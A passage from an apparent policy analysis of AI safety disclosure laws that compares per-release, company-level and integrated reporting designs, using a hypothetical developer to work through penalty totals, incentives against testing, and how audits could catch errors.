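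Pao and colleagues expect the new AI laws to create many more records of this sort. Connecticut's SB 5, for instance, requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous reports of catastrophic risk. When a company's record is out of date, a plaintiff often has most trouble proving that the company knew it. If the company's public report was more reassuring than those summaries, the plaintiff could use them to argue that the company knew the report understated the risk.

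One reason to keep both company reports and release documents is that developers who write for several readers have more chances to contradict themselves. Comparing the two records works less well where an agency holds one in confidence, as with California's internal-use summaries. In the Cruise case, the comparison became possible after an accident with a victim, and the state had a permit it could suspend. A company can also follow the lawyers' advice to use plain, non-technical language in public, because a court is less likely to measure such language against a standard. This would be safer for the company but would make its public statements less useful to everyone else.

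### How fines add up

Fines differ under the three designs because the state laws cap the fine for each violation. Suppose Fir falsely claims to monitor all its internal agents, leaves the claim uncorrected for 90 days, and releases models on days 1, 31 and 61. The claim would appear in three cards under the per-release design, in one company report under the company-level design, and in one company report and three supplements that cite it under the integrated design.

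The table assumes that each document counts as one violation. The figures for New York and Illinois apply the penalty for later violations to every violation after the first. The last column instead counts $1 million for each day that each document was public.

| Design | Documents with the false claim | California's maximum | New York's or Illinois's maximum | Maximum with daily counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
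| Per-release | 3 | $3 million | $7 million | $180 million |
| Company-level | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $90 million |
| Integrated | 4 | $4 million | $10 million | $270 million |

Moving a false statement from the release documents to a company report would cut the maximum fine in California by two-thirds, though the statement would be just as harmful. Incorporation by reference would reverse this reduction. If a supplement legally contains the passages it cites, a false passage in the company record counts as a new false statement at every release. A legislature could also make the fine for a company-level record large enough by counting each day of a violation separately, without requiring any release documents.

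These totals are uncertain, because a court might treat three cards that contain the same false sentence as a single violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also unclear what would count as violating a framework in California. The law ties each fine to the severity of the violation, so a judge could award much less than the maximum. The FRONTIER Act's general rule on false statements would not cover a claim that appeared only in a company-wide report, whatever the daily fine.

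The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. At $400 an hour, one of Fir's quarterly reports costs $600,000 to write. If an agency always noticed a missing report and fined the company $1 million, California's maximum, Fir would save money by filing. But if the agency caught a careless or false report only one time in ten, the expected fine would be $100,000, a sixth of the cost of writing the report. Fir would then have a much stronger financial reason to file a report than to make it accurate. If each day counted as a separate violation, the expected fine over 90 days would be $9 million.

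For a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, the EU's maximum fine is 3%, or €600 million, whether the fault lies in one Model Report or five. This suits a company-level record well, but the size of the cap matters little if the Commission cannot discover the fault.

### Whether disclosure discourages testing

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that ability-based triggers reward a company for not looking for dangerous abilities, and this objection applies to all three designs. A company that finds a dangerous ability has to write the result down, show that its safeguards are adequate, and risk a fine or a lawsuit if the description is wrong, so it may choose to test less.

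System cards appear often and follow a similar pattern, so a reader who has seen the previous one may notice that a test has disappeared. A company report that covers many models can omit a test for some of them and still look complete. However, a developer that writes full cards for twelve releases a year has more reason to settle on a short list of tests that it can repeat quickly. A longer company report would leave more room for slow, open-ended research.

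Existing commitments suggest that companies would neglect open-ended research. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, and most got close to zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks. The frameworks mostly cover listed dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. A fine for breaking a framework cannot punish a company for failing to look for a risk the framework never mentioned.

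A law could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by naming some tests that every developer must run and requiring any developer that skips one to say so and explain why. Failing to disclose a skipped test would then itself be a violation. The law could also limit the consequences for a company that finds a danger, reports it promptly and acts on it. California's good-faith exemption already covers honest mistakes in a company's statements, but it does not protect the company from every consequence of testing for dangers.

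None of this is evidence that disclosure laws reduce testing in practice. The oldest of the three state laws has been in force for less than a year, and the Chinese figures show that companies often publish little when no law requires it. A modest loss of voluntary testing might be acceptable, particularly if the law set a minimum.

### What auditors can repair

Illinois's audit requirement moves regulation from asking companies to document their safety practices to asking them to show that the practices work as intended, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Legislators elsewhere have hesitated to require outside evaluation. New York's bill began with such a requirement but lost it after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS. California's SB 53 gained a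 similar requirement in July 2025 and lost it before the final text. A Michigan bill also includes one, but CSIS considers the bill far from passing.

An audit can fix different problems in each design. Under a per-release design, an auditor can check that the test results in a card match the company's records, which customers cannot do. The auditor could also judge whether releases without a card should have had one. Frequent releases make this hard. Suppose that two of Fir's twelve cards contain a serious error and a yearly audit examines four cards chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one of the bad cards is 1 − (210 / 495), or about 58%, and examining six raises it to about 77%. Either way, the audit comes after customers have relied on the cards, so it mostly improves the next year's cards.

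Illinois requires the auditor to describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, so a reader should be able to tell whether it checked every card or only a sample. The lead auditor must also sign the results.

An auditor of a company-level record is mainly useful for finding what has changed since the company last updated it, which requires looking at the whole period. If a safeguard was off for one month of the year, an auditor who inspected it on a single day would have about a one-in-twelve chance of finding it off, while one who read the full year's logs would find the gap. The law would have to require companies to keep those logs. The setting that switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters on its contractors' platforms also switched off logging, so an auditor there would have had to notice that the logs were missing.

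Companies could also do more of this checking themselves. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored 0% for involving an internal audit team. Those companies may have nobody assigned to compare the safety record with what engineers are doing. If so, an outside auditor who visits once a year would find faults that an employee could have caught in a week.

The integrated design gives an auditor the least to check for the amount it covers. If Fir's twelve supplements all cite the same five passages of the company record, the auditor has five claims to trace through the year. In twelve full cards, those claims would appear as sixty statements, perhaps in slightly different words. With good logs, the auditor could determine when each passage was true, and therefore which supplements were accurate when Fir published them. An error in one passage would affect every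 release that relied on it, so the law should require the company to correct the record when the auditor finds the error, without waiting for the next quarterly report.
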